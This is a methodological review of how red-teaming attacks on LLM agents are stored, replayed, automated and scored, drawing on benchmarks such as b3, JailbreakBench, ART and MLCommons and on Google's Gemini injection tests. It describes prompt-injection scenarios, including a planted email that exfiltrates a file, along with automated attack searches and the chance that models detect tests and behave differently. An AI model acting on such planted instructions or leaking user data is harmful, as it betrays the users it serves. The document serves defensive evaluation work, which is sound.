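*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) solves this problem by saving the agent's state at the moment of the attack. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software has to send everything the model needs each time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Anyone who saves that text can recreate the call. The paper's "threat snapshot" consists of this saved state, a rule for inserting an attack and a rule for scoring the result.

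Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, save other details with each jailbreak, such as the target's answer, the verdict and the number of queries the attack needed. A record for the planted email could combine the two approaches:

| Field | Entry for the planted email |
|---|---|
| Origin | A red teamer found it in April, after 40 attempts in one afternoon |
| Attacker | A stranger who knows only what the company has published |
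| State of the agent | The user has asked for a summary of unread mail, and the assistant has fetched six messages. The record holds all the text the model receives |
| Point of insertion | The body of the fourth message, which comes from an outside address |
| Attack text | Instructions disguised as a routine office request, kept in a restricted folder |
| Attacker's goal | Get a private file from the cloud drive to an outside address |
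| Scoring rule | A program checks whether a decoy file left the account. An unsent draft with the file attached counts as a partial success |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature, filters, tool versions and date |
| Runs | 90 successes in 300 runs before the patch; 59 clean runs required at each release |
| Reworded variants | Ten, each with its own success rate before the patch |
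| Harmless twin | The user asks the assistant to send the same file to an outside accountant, and it must do so |

Without the harmless counterpart, the developers could pass the test by making the assistant refuse to send anything. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

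The developers use the variants to check whether the patch blocks more than one wording, but rewording can also weaken an attack. When Bazinska and colleagues had a language model adapt attacks to new agents, the attacks became much less effective. The developers should therefore try each variant on the unpatched assistant first and discard any that never work.

The record includes one successful email but not the 39 failed attempts that led to it, though the number of attempts gives a rough idea of how hard the attack was to find.

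A frozen call also omits what happens before and after it. The company's spam filter might have stopped the email, or the sending tool might have blocked the outside address. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot can't show how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document.

They suggest splitting a longer attack into one snapshot per step and using the lowest score as a lower bound on the risk, since the attacker may have other routes. For any single route, though, the lowest success rate is an upper bound. For example, two independent steps that each succeed half the time will both succeed only a quarter of the time.

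### How b3 kept 210 attacks out of 194,331

Bazinska and colleagues at Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute used threat snapshots to build a benchmark called b3. It covers ten imaginary agents. One is a legal assistant similar to the email assistant. The attacker plants text in a court filing to make the legal assistant email protected witness details to an outsider. Each agent has three levels of protection: brief security instructions, fuller instructions, or the brief instructions plus a second check by the same model.

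Lakera collected the attacks through a new version of its Gandalf game. The site assigned each player one of seven models and scored every attempt from 0 to 100, and players needed more than 75 to advance. Programs did the scoring, mostly by comparing the output with a target text, because players might have attacked a language-model judge instead of the agent. The 947 users produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

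The researchers then sent every successful attack to all seven models and averaged each attack's scores. For each agent at each level of protection, they kept the seven attacks with the highest averages, 210 in all. Because the averages cover several models and repeated runs, an attack was unlikely to be selected because of a single lucky success. The 210 attacks had a mean score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lakera withheld the strongest attacks from its public dataset, where the mean was 0.18, so a system tested with the public attacks will probably look much more secure than it would against the original 210.

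To test a model, the researchers send each agent's 21 attacks to all three of its versions, five times each, and average the scores of the 3,150 answers. Some answers earn partial credit, so the average is not an attack success rate. For example, the legal assistant can score 0.5 by emailing the right address with the wrong contents. The paper's confidence intervals cover only variation between repeated runs, so they don't show how much the score would change with a different set of attacks.

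Averaging across seven models discards attacks that are specific to one. An attack that always works on one model and never on the other six averages 0.14, below even the mean for the public set. If the email assistant runs on that one model, its developers need this attack, but it would almost certainly not be selected.

Bazinska and colleagues tested other selection rules, including one that took an attack for each model at each level, and most of the ranking stayed the same. In another check, they ignored each attack's score on the model it was developed against, and the ranking didn't change. This is good evidence that b3 isn't unfair to the seven models in the game. But a ranking can stay the same while every model's measured vulnerability rises, so the checks don't show how much risk the discarded attacks would have revealed.

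The checks may also have covered few models. The main evaluation included 34, but the paper reports that a correlation of 0.57 between two rankings is higher than about 90% of random rankings would produce. With 34 models, that figure would be above 99.9%. A figure of 90% fits a ranking of seven models, so the checks probably covered only the models from the game.

### Keeping attacks for each model

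Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from its 2025 contest, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes how the organisers filtered these successes with a stricter judge, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of scenario and model. This produced 4,700 attacks of a possible 4,840. Because the organisers sampled separately for each model, an attack that worked on only one model could stay in the set.

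The organisers tried these attacks on 19 models. A single query produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. This is partly because ART has about 107 attacks per scenario, so 100 different queries use most of them, including the few that had already worked on the model in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini weren't in the contest, so they are fairer tests, and the attacks worked well on them too.

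ART is larger, but its 4,700 attacks include groups of near-identical ones that the organisers found worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. One template, with a slot for the harmful task, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A team that keeps many copies of such a template will mostly measure whether the target resists that template. If it removes all but one copy, it may miss small changes in wording that matter. A reasonable compromise is to keep the copies but report results by group.

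The two benchmarks also gave different results on how reasoning affects security. In b3, most models resisted attacks better when they reasoned before answering. The ART results were inconclusive, with a slight benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for o3-mini. The sets use different attacks and scenarios, so a buyer shouldn't treat either result as a general property of reasoning models.

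### Reusing published jailbreaks

Research papers are an even easier source of attacks than contests. *HarmBench* (2024) ran 18 automated attack methods on 33 models, partly because earlier papers had tested their methods in ways that were hard to compare. It supplied a common set of harmful behaviours and a trained judge. *JailbreakBench*, released soon afterwards, put more emphasis on preserving the attack texts. Many researchers had withheld theirs, and some websites where people shared jailbreaks had gone offline.

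A shared judge is useful only if it is accurate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench's judge as matching human verdicts about as well as GPT-4 does. But when Chao and colleagues compared judges with expert labels on 300 examples, HarmBench's judge agreed with the experts on 78.3%, GPT-4 on 90.3% and simple keyword matching on 56.0%. A third of the examples were harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones, which may have been particularly hard for a judge trained to detect harmful behaviour.

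Published success rates are a poor guide to which attacks are worth storing, because papers measure success differently. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests that seven jailbreak papers used. One used keyword matching, another checked whether the model had answered directly, and a third had a language model rate violations of OpenAI's policy from 1 to 5. *JailMeter* counts only a complete answer to the original request as a success, and many reported successes would fail that test.

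The industry consortium MLCommons ran into this problem when it assembled its own benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They blame inconsistent definitions of success, newer models that may resist old attacks better, and attacks tuned to one model that don't work well on others.

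### The MLCommons benchmark and its resilience gap

Maple and colleagues compare each system with itself. They first send it a harmful request in plain words, then the same request rewritten with a known jailbreak. The resilience gap is the rise in the share of unsafe answers:

resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate without attack

A system that already gives many unsafe answers can have a small gap, so the gap has to be read alongside the unsafe rate.

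The benchmark has 264 plain requests, or seeds, with 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. To choose them, the team tried about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems. They kept prompts that at least two systems had answered unsafely, favoured those that most systems had handled safely, and had two reviewers pick the final set. This selection leaves room for attacks to raise the unsafe rate, but the rate without an attack is therefore not an estimate of how systems respond to harmful requests in general.

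Across eight open-weight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The figures cover 11 attacks, because the team excluded a twelfth that its judge couldn't assess properly. Most of the rise came from the three smaller systems, whose gap averaged about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally, the average gap for the five larger ones must have been close to zero.

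The kind of attack also made a large difference. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a set structure produced them 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text produced them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, only slightly more often than the plain requests.

Some results for individual categories of harm are based on very few answers. The unsafe rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% without an attack to 16.67% with one, the largest gap of any category. Testing 24 seeds on eight systems gives only 192 answers without an attack, so 1.56% is three answers. The rise is probably real, but its size is less certain than the decimal places suggest.

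### Calibrating the judge

The MLCommons judge is a group of language models. It checks for a refusal, decodes the answer if necessary, and scores the rest on two questions: whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and whether it gives practical help. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and a 2 on either question makes the answer unsafe. An answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the second question applies.

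People labelled 859 answers to calibrate the judge. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two underlying scores. One person labelled each of the rest. The judge passed 16.4% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark's main results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even if every answer were safe, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. Either the calibration answers were much harder to judge than most of the benchmark's answers, or the paper describes the error rate incorrectly. Either way, readers can't use the calibration to correct the reported rates of 11.08% and 18.65%.

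Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise and rely more on grades relative to a reference system. Relative grades help if the judge makes similar errors on every system, because those errors tend to cancel. But Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary with the system and the attack.

### Systems that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, whatever those prompts ask for.

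Suppose a system answers 10% of plain harmful requests. Its developers have trained it on published jailbreaks, so it recognises 80% of the rewritten requests as attacks and refuses them. It answers 30% of the other 20%, so its unsafe rate under attack is 6% and its resilience gap is −4 points. The system looks stronger under attack than without it, but an attacker who finds a disguise it doesn't recognise will succeed 30% of the time, three times the rate for plain requests.

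A system may also fail to decode a request and reply with something harmless, or the judge may fail to decode the answer. Chance could produce a small negative gap too. Each system gave only 264 answers to the plain requests, so an unsafe rate near 11% has a margin of error of roughly four points, even if the seeds were a random sample. The MLCommons results can't separate these causes.

Testing a harmless request in the same disguise would help show what the system is reacting to. If it refuses to explain how to bake bread when the question is put in a familiar jailbreak template, it is reacting to the template. Maple and colleagues say they may test for this in future. They expect that refusing known jailbreak formats will inconvenience users little, which is plausible for a chatbot because few people put ordinary requests in those formats. It is less plausible for the email assistant,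 since legitimate emails often contain instructions. The developers should therefore add a second harmless twin to their record, in which a colleague's email asks for a file and the assistant has to include the request in its summary without acting on it.

A model might also recognise that it is in a test, even if it doesn't recognise the attack. Some stored scenarios make this easy. In b3, one scenario has a financial adviser assess a company called PonziCorp, and another has an attacker try to make a chatbot talk only about Winnie-the-Pooh. A model that notices such details might behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or less cautiously because nothing appears to be at stake. The benchmark scores only the output, so it can't detect either effect.

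The company could check for this by replaying the planted email in two inboxes, one with obviously invented names and one that closely imitates a real employee's mail. A clear difference in success rates would show that results from artificial inboxes don't carry over to realistic ones. The difference wouldn't prove that the model had detected the test, because the extra detail in the realistic inbox could also have distracted it.

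### Ageing and renewal

JailbreakBench shows how quickly a stored collection of attacks can become outdated. Its first attacks included some written for Vicuna and Llama 2, open models from 2023, and some from a website of hand-written jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues hoped the collection would provide a stable basis for comparison, but they also suggested that developers use it to train models against jailbreaks. Once developers train on it, it is no longer an independent test of their models.

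Recent models resist many old tricks, as Franco found with fixed transformations on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Stored attacks from better sources may keep working for longer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 stored templates, most from experienced red teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Earlier studies had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers, which developers could also read.

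*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes managing security benchmarks like a consumer price index, in which statisticians regularly update the basket of goods to match what people buy. It suggests running new rounds every few months, as in fuzzing competitions, or using programs to generate new tasks from databases of newly reported flaws. Gray Swan similarly planned to renew ART through later contests.

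Replacing the attacks in a test set makes it harder to measure progress. MLCommons reported a gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that systems became safer, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. When statistical offices change the basket of goods in a price index, they price both the old and new baskets for a period. A benchmark team could similarly run the old and new attacks on the same systems whenever it changes the set. If systems fail on 5% of the old attacks and 20% of the new ones, a later failure rate of 15% on the new set is an improvement, even though it is three times the old set's rate.

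Teams also need rules for retiring attacks. An attack that fails on every current system no longer helps rank them, so teams should remove it from the scored set, though the developers of the email assistant should keep it in their regression suite. Teams should also remove an attack from the scored set when it becomes public or when developers have trained on it, even if it still works.

Before retiring an attack because it has stopped working, the developers should replay it on an old version of the assistant where it used to succeed. If it fails there too, the test setup is probably at fault. For the email assistant, a change in message format could keep the planted text from reaching the model, so every version would pass.

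### Secrecy and outside checks

Attacks stay useful for testing longer if they are kept secret, and criminals gain less from them. MLCommons withholds the identities of its attacks, the rewritten prompts and the judge's configuration. It publishes the overall method, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, and keeps the full evidence for authorised reviewers. Maple and colleagues point out that open prompts let developers train for the test, and that open judges let them tune answers to the judge. They also cite BenchRisk, a project that found that most public benchmarks score near zero for longevity.

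Chao and colleagues made the opposite choice so that other researchers could reproduce results and build on them. Within two months of the preliminary release, other teams were using JailbreakBench's attacks, harmful requests and judge instructions. Open release also lets outsiders find mistakes the benchmark's team missed.

The MLCommons paper gives an example of a flaw that outsiders could miss in a secret test set. The team had meant to exclude any model that helped to create the attacks. After running the tests, it discovered that one attack had used a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was also among the systems under test. The team disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change that system's grade. Readers can check the reasoning but not the underlying data, and they couldn't have discovered the overlap if the team had missed it. So far, the outside review includes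 an inspection of the attack code by an MLCommons member organisation, which is useful but not fully independent.

As a compromise, Lakera published the code for b3 with a weaker set of attacks. Outsiders can check how the benchmark works, but they can't reproduce the main ranking, and the quality of the attacks affected that ranking more than any other part of the selection process. Before the release, Lakera also offered the affected model providers the chance to patch their models. Patching protects users, but a provider that does it will score better on later runs, even though its models may be little better at resisting new attacks.

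Attacks are also hard to keep secret once testing begins, because a team that tests a hosted model sends them to the provider, which may log them. MLCommons tested only open-weight models partly for this reason, so its first results don't cover the closed models that many companies use.

The email company would probably do best to give its developers one set of attacks and have someone outside their team keep another from the same sources. If the assistant blocks every attack in the developers' set but fails on 8% of the held-out ones, the developers have probably tuned it to the attacks they could see. An outside auditor should be able to rerun the held-out set and read a sample of the judge's verdicts. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and release the attacks once they are retired and no longer dangerous.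 Outsiders could then confirm which attacks the company had used, though only after the results had lost much of their value to buyers.

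## Automated attackers and the developers' own testing programmes

Every stored attack eventually goes out of date, however carefully a team guards it. The developers of the email assistant could instead store an automated search for attacks, like the ones Nasr and colleagues used, and run it afresh against each version of the assistant. The search method would stay the same while the attacks it finds change with the assistant.

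### What has to stay fixed

The developers need to keep the scenarios the same, along with everything that affects the strength of the search: the exact attacking model, its instructions and example attacks, the number of queries, the feedback it gets, and the judge. They can fix the random seed too, but the two searches will still diverge once a new version of the assistant gives a different reply, because the attacking model then receives different text. A fixed seed is useful for rerunning a search on an identical build to find a fault in the test. To compare two versions, the developers need many searches with different seeds.

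Developers can then expect roughly the same success rate, but not the same emails, when they repeat the test on the same version. The three runs of a genetic search in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, for example, had similar overall success rates but succeeded on partly different requests. Suppose a search succeeds in 20 of 40 runs against the old version and 12 of 40 against the new one. If the runs are independent, two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. With 50 successes in 100 runs against 30 in 100, they would do so less than 0.5% of the time. A hundred searches can require hundreds of thousands of queries, far more than a replay.

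Success rates from different attacking models don't show whether an assistant has improved. Suppose an old attacker succeeded in 20% of scenarios in April, and a newer one succeeds in 30% in October. The assistant may have got worse, or the new attacker may simply be stronger. If the developers run the new attacker on April's version and it succeeds in 45% of scenarios, the assistant has improved. They can check this only if they can still run the old version.

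An attacking model can also change without the developers' knowledge if they rent it from a provider. Some models sometimes refuse to help with red teaming because the request looks malicious. If an update makes the attacker refuse more often, the attacker will find fewer flaws and the assistant will look safer. The developers should therefore count the attacker's refusals separately from its failed attacks.

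Testers can avoid unannounced changes to the attacking model by running an open model on their own computers. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attacker that runs on a compressed model with seven billion parameters and one consumer graphics card. It succeeded on every request against all 36 target models. A success rate that is always 100% is useless for comparing versions, though the number of queries could still differ. *REPRO* measured the number of queries for five of the targets, and the median was 24.

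The 100% figure also depends on the judge. The same judge scores attempts during the search, stops the search when it accepts one, and supplies the final result. Each attempt is another chance for a false positive, as when a team replays one attack many times. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that the search and the result share a judge. A second judge, used only on the final answers, would catch some of these errors.

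Even if an automated attacker is kept exactly the same, it becomes less realistic as real attackers get better tools. The developers could keep one old attacker to measure change and use the best one available to look for new flaws.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In a typical scenario, a user who mentioned their passport number earlier in a conversation asks Gemini to summarise an email. The attacker has planted text in the email to make Gemini send the number to an outside address.

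The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so one text has to work in many conversations. For conversation i, let Sᵢ(x) be 1 if the planted text x gets the private information out and 0 if it doesn't. The search looks for the x that maximises

(S₁(x) + … + Sₙ(x)) / n

over a set of invented conversations. The team then measures the success rate of x on 500 conversations that the search did not use.

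The team uses three kinds of search to find text that makes Gemini produce the tool call an attacker wants. In TAP, a tree search similar to Franco's, the team scores each failure by how many edits would turn Gemini's output into that call. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments to a blunt request and keeps those that make the harmful call more likely. Actor-Critic and Beam Search use the probabilities Gemini assigns to possible outputs, which an outsider might have to estimate.

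People working by hand produced the first successful attacks, but the team found that manual testing could not keep up with random variation and the pace of new models. Automated searches against an undefended Gemini 2.0 found a text that worked in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario tested. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that these searches had generated. The table compares the Flash versions of both models, without the protections Google adds in its products:

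| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which the table shows is 47 percentage points averaged over all six comparisons. An attacker would choose the search that works best, which is TAP in every column. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for calendar invitations.

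Replaying old attacks gave a much more favourable result. The team's 1,799 prompts containing texts optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on the replay alone. The replay covered five tools and three kinds of private data, so its 18% is not directly comparable with any single figure in the table, but it gave no reason to expect a result like 94.6%.

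The figures in the table slightly overstate the attacker's success because, for each search, the team reported whichever text did best on the 500 test conversations. If a search produced 20 texts that each worked half the time, the best would appear to succeed about 54% of the time. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between the replay and the fresh search.

Repeating the tests over time also showed that Gemini's general abilities improved much more than its resistance to injection. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to hijack.

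The team also found a reason to keep replaying old attacks. It tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, first with texts optimised against the undefended model and then with a fresh search against each defence. The fresh search did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of search and defence. The old texts did better in the other eight, where running only the fresh search would have underestimated the risk. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without removing the weakness, as thermometer encoding did with image classifiers.

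### Training against the attacker

Google used the same three searches to generate its training attacks and to test the trained model. A stored attacker can become less useful as a test when it is reused this way, much as a stored set of attacks does. Gemini 2.5 may have resisted Beam Search so well because it had learned to ignore strings of random fragments. That protection is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar method. Shi and colleagues accept that they can't measure protection against unknown kinds of attack.

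The training data excluded the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether protection carries over to a new tool. Protection mostly carried over against Actor-Critic and Beam Search, but barely against TAP. A developer could likewise reserve one attack search method for testing only.

OpenAI tests its browser agent with a more powerful attacker, trained by reinforcement learning. Before the attacker finalizes an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, often several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI hopes this extra information will help it find attacks before they do.

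When the automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on the cases where it fails. OpenAI also looks for fixes outside the model, such as better monitoring. When it sees real attackers using a technique, it adds that technique to the same process. A new class of attack prompted the December 2025 update, which gave all users of the browser a newly trained agent.

OpenAI considers it an advantage that the attacker improves whenever the underlying language models do. These improvements should help it find new flaws, but they make success rates hard to compare over time. If the attacker succeeds 10% of the time before and after an update, the attacker and the agent may both have improved, or neither may have. OpenAI could tell which by saving a copy of the attacker with each release and running old and new attackers against old and new agents. OpenAI gives no success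 rates, so readers can't tell how much safer the update made the agent.

### Rebuilding published attackers

Most companies can't train an attacker on this scale, but they can use methods from research papers. A paper often leaves out details that affect how well an attack works, and its code may not run in another team's test system. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn papers into working attacks with a common format. One model writes a plan from the paper, another writes the code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average.

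The team rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the original code. It tested each on a model and set of requests from the original paper. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

This average looks excellent mainly because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The gaps ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and averaged 5.7 points when direction is ignored. Six of the 30 attacks were off by more than 10 points. A company that took one rebuilt attack from the collection could therefore get one that is noticeably weaker or stronger than the original.

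The repair process also pushed the average upwards. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, a second coding agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it, but it did not do this for attacks that did too well. Six attacks went through this extra step. Without it, the overall average would have been one to two points below zero. That is still small, but the near-perfect average is partly due to correcting errors in only one direction.

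Some of the rebuilt attacks that beat their published success rates differed from the originals. The rebuilt version of SATA-MLM, which hides a key word and gets the model to fill it in, succeeded 88% of the time instead of the published 68%. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to stronger retries, which also make the rebuilt version a less faithful copy. Differences in judging may explain other gaps, because the team used GPT-4o where the original judge was unavailable or impractical, including for three attacks that people had originally judged.

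For five attacks, the team compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and its original code. Average success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. For one complicated attack, the code added almost 49 percentage points. Developers who want to preserve an attacker should therefore save the running program, since a written description may not be enough to rebuild it.

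Fang and colleagues put all 30 attacks in one system, so they could run them on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 29.5% of the time on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 9% and half the attacks never worked, yet one succeeded 82% of the time. A company that stored only one attack could easily have picked one that never worked on its model.

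Methods that learn from the target's replies had the highest average success rate across the ten models. But on GPT-5.1 they succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 51% for methods that generate many versions and keep the best. A company should therefore store several kinds of attacker, including some that don't use feedback.

### Attackers in simulated agents

These rebuilt attackers were designed for chatbots. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) tested what happens when the target can also use tools. In their system, the attack method suggests the next message, and a separate controlling model decides what to do with the suggestion. The controlling model can also delete failed turns from the conversation the target sees, so that an early refusal doesn't make later ones more likely. It can give the target simulated tools and return invented results, so the researchers can see whether the target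 would take a dangerous action without the action actually happening.

Dou and Yang ran three attacks that build up over several turns, using 200 harmful requests and a Llama model with eight billion parameters. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation and revises the plan as it goes, succeeded on 65% of requests in its original form and 76% in AJAR. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and the original succeeded on 25 where the AJAR version failed. Dou and Yang report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but a standard test on these paired counts gives about 0.01, so the improvement is still probably real.

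In 36 of the 47 cases where only AJAR succeeded, it had first deleted earlier turns of the conversation. Someone using a chatbot through its API can do the same, because they control which parts of the conversation the model sees. A stranger who emails the assistant can't remove a suspicious message from its inbox, so a stored attacker for the email assistant shouldn't be able to delete turns either. Otherwise it would have powers that the company's threat model doesn't include.

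Adding tools had mixed effects:

| Attack in AJAR | Without tools | With tools | Requests gained | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

The two falls are much too large to be explained by chance. The rise for ActorAttack is less certain, because if tools made no difference, gains and losses would still be at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. Dou and Yang think tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. They didn't test this explanation directly, and a larger model might handle tools and long conversations differently.

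The requests on which the attacks succeeded also changed. With tools, X-Teaming failed on 64 requests that had worked in a chatbot but succeeded on 23 that had not. A developer who tested only the requests that had worked in a chatbot would see many failures and miss the new successes. The three attacks also used different success criteria, so their success rates are a poor basis for ranking them.

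### New strategies and new wordings

A search that keeps only its best attack tends to find many versions of one idea. Diversity-seeking search tries to avoid this by keeping the best attack of each kind. For the email assistant, the developers might draw up a grid whose rows are harms, such as stealing a file or deleting a message, and whose columns are methods, such as a fake office request or an appeal to urgency. A language model rewrites an attack from one cell to suit another, and the new version replaces the second cell's current attack if it works better. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, as an earlier method that used this general approach to produce varied attacks on language models.

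A full grid is good evidence that the developers have tried every combination they thought of. But people choose the rows and columns, so an attack based on a different idea has no cell of its own. The search might still produce one by chance, but someone reading the results would have to notice it.

REPRO's search draws on 14 families of attack from published research and can combine several in one prompt. A combination may work where its parts fail, and would reasonably count as new to a defender who has seen only the parts. REPRO can also select for several goals at once, such as success and difficulty of detection. The experiments selected only for success, so they don't show whether selecting for several goals produces more varied attacks.

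Google's experience suggests that even a large and varied set of texts can leave gaps. Google gave successful attacks to a language model, which adapted them to new scenarios and writing styles and produced many thousands more. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on these, but TAP still found a text that worked 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. The training data left out the calendar tool, so the gap may be due to the missing tool as much as to the wording.

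OpenAI makes the strongest claim of novelty, that its trained attacker found strategies missing from its human tests and outside reports. It doesn't explain how it decided that two attacks used different strategies. In a more convincing test, people would group human and automated attacks by strategy without knowing which were which, and researchers would then count the groups that contained only automated attacks.

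Rewording an attack is still useful. In the Gray Swan contest, most strategies had similar success rates, and individual players' templates seemed to matter more. A search that only finds better wordings could therefore expose serious flaws, but its results wouldn't show that the developers had considered every kind of attack.

### An agent that runs the tests

To set up these searches, someone has to choose the attacks, write the configuration and connect a judge. The security company Dreadnode built an agent that does this from a description in plain English. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one person used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals and succeeded 85% of the time.

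Two of the three attack methods succeeded every time. If the attacks were split evenly among the methods, the third must have succeeded about 55% of the time. Llama Scout is a medium-sized open model from April 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how the agent would do against a current leading model.

Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged them. It may be biased towards accepting answers that resemble those its attacks were meant to produce, and any misunderstanding of a goal would affect both steps. Dreadnode chose it because some better-protected models refused to run the tests.

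Dreadnode's paper acknowledges that a full assessment takes closer to days, and nobody has formally compared the agent with expert humans. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and testing systems with little history of attack. A company without in-house experts would most want help in these areas. Help Net Security also warns that an agent can produce hundreds of findings that someone must then sort into real risks and errors in judging, and the three hours don't include this work.

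### Dividing the work

Developers mostly use people to find new ideas for attacks, programs to search for variations, and stored test suites to check that old flaws stay fixed. The links between these methods matter because a red teamer's discovery is of little use if it never reaches the automated searches or the stored tests.

Google describes a continuous process for defending its Workspace products, which include Gmail and Google Docs. Specialist teams simulate attackers, and Google catalogues new attacks from internal and external sources. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site that collects articles for programmers, Google also pays outsiders who report flaws and watches public sources for new methods. A tool called Simula turns each discovery into many artificial examples, which Google uses to retrain its filters. The company then tests its defences in end-to-end simulations.

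For the email assistant, a similar process might begin with a red teamer who extracts files through a calendar invitation. The developers save a full record of the case and give it to the automated attacker as an example. The attacker finds thirty variations. The developers use twenty to improve the assistant and keep ten for testing. They add the original case and those ten variations to the regression suite. If one of these attacks starts working again six months later, a person investigates why and looks for related flaws.

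Thirty variations of one attack are closely related, so blocking the ten held-out ones would show only that the developers had defended against that one idea. They would still need a separate attacker, or people who had not seen the case, to look for other kinds of attack.

Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products, but the company now argues that no internal team has all the expertise it needs. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. The alliance funds 18 university laboratories on six continents and includes a network of specialists who can test for problems in particular languages, regions or technical fields. An automated attacker could translate an attack into another language, but it might fail to identify what would cause harm in an unfamiliar region.

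The alliance is too new to have published results. Its university grants come without conditions, so the laboratories don't have to test Microsoft's products. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, which would pay for only a small amount of skilled testing.

Microsoft said separately in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it would develop shared datasets, methods and workflows with CAISI to make adversarial tests more systematic and reproducible.

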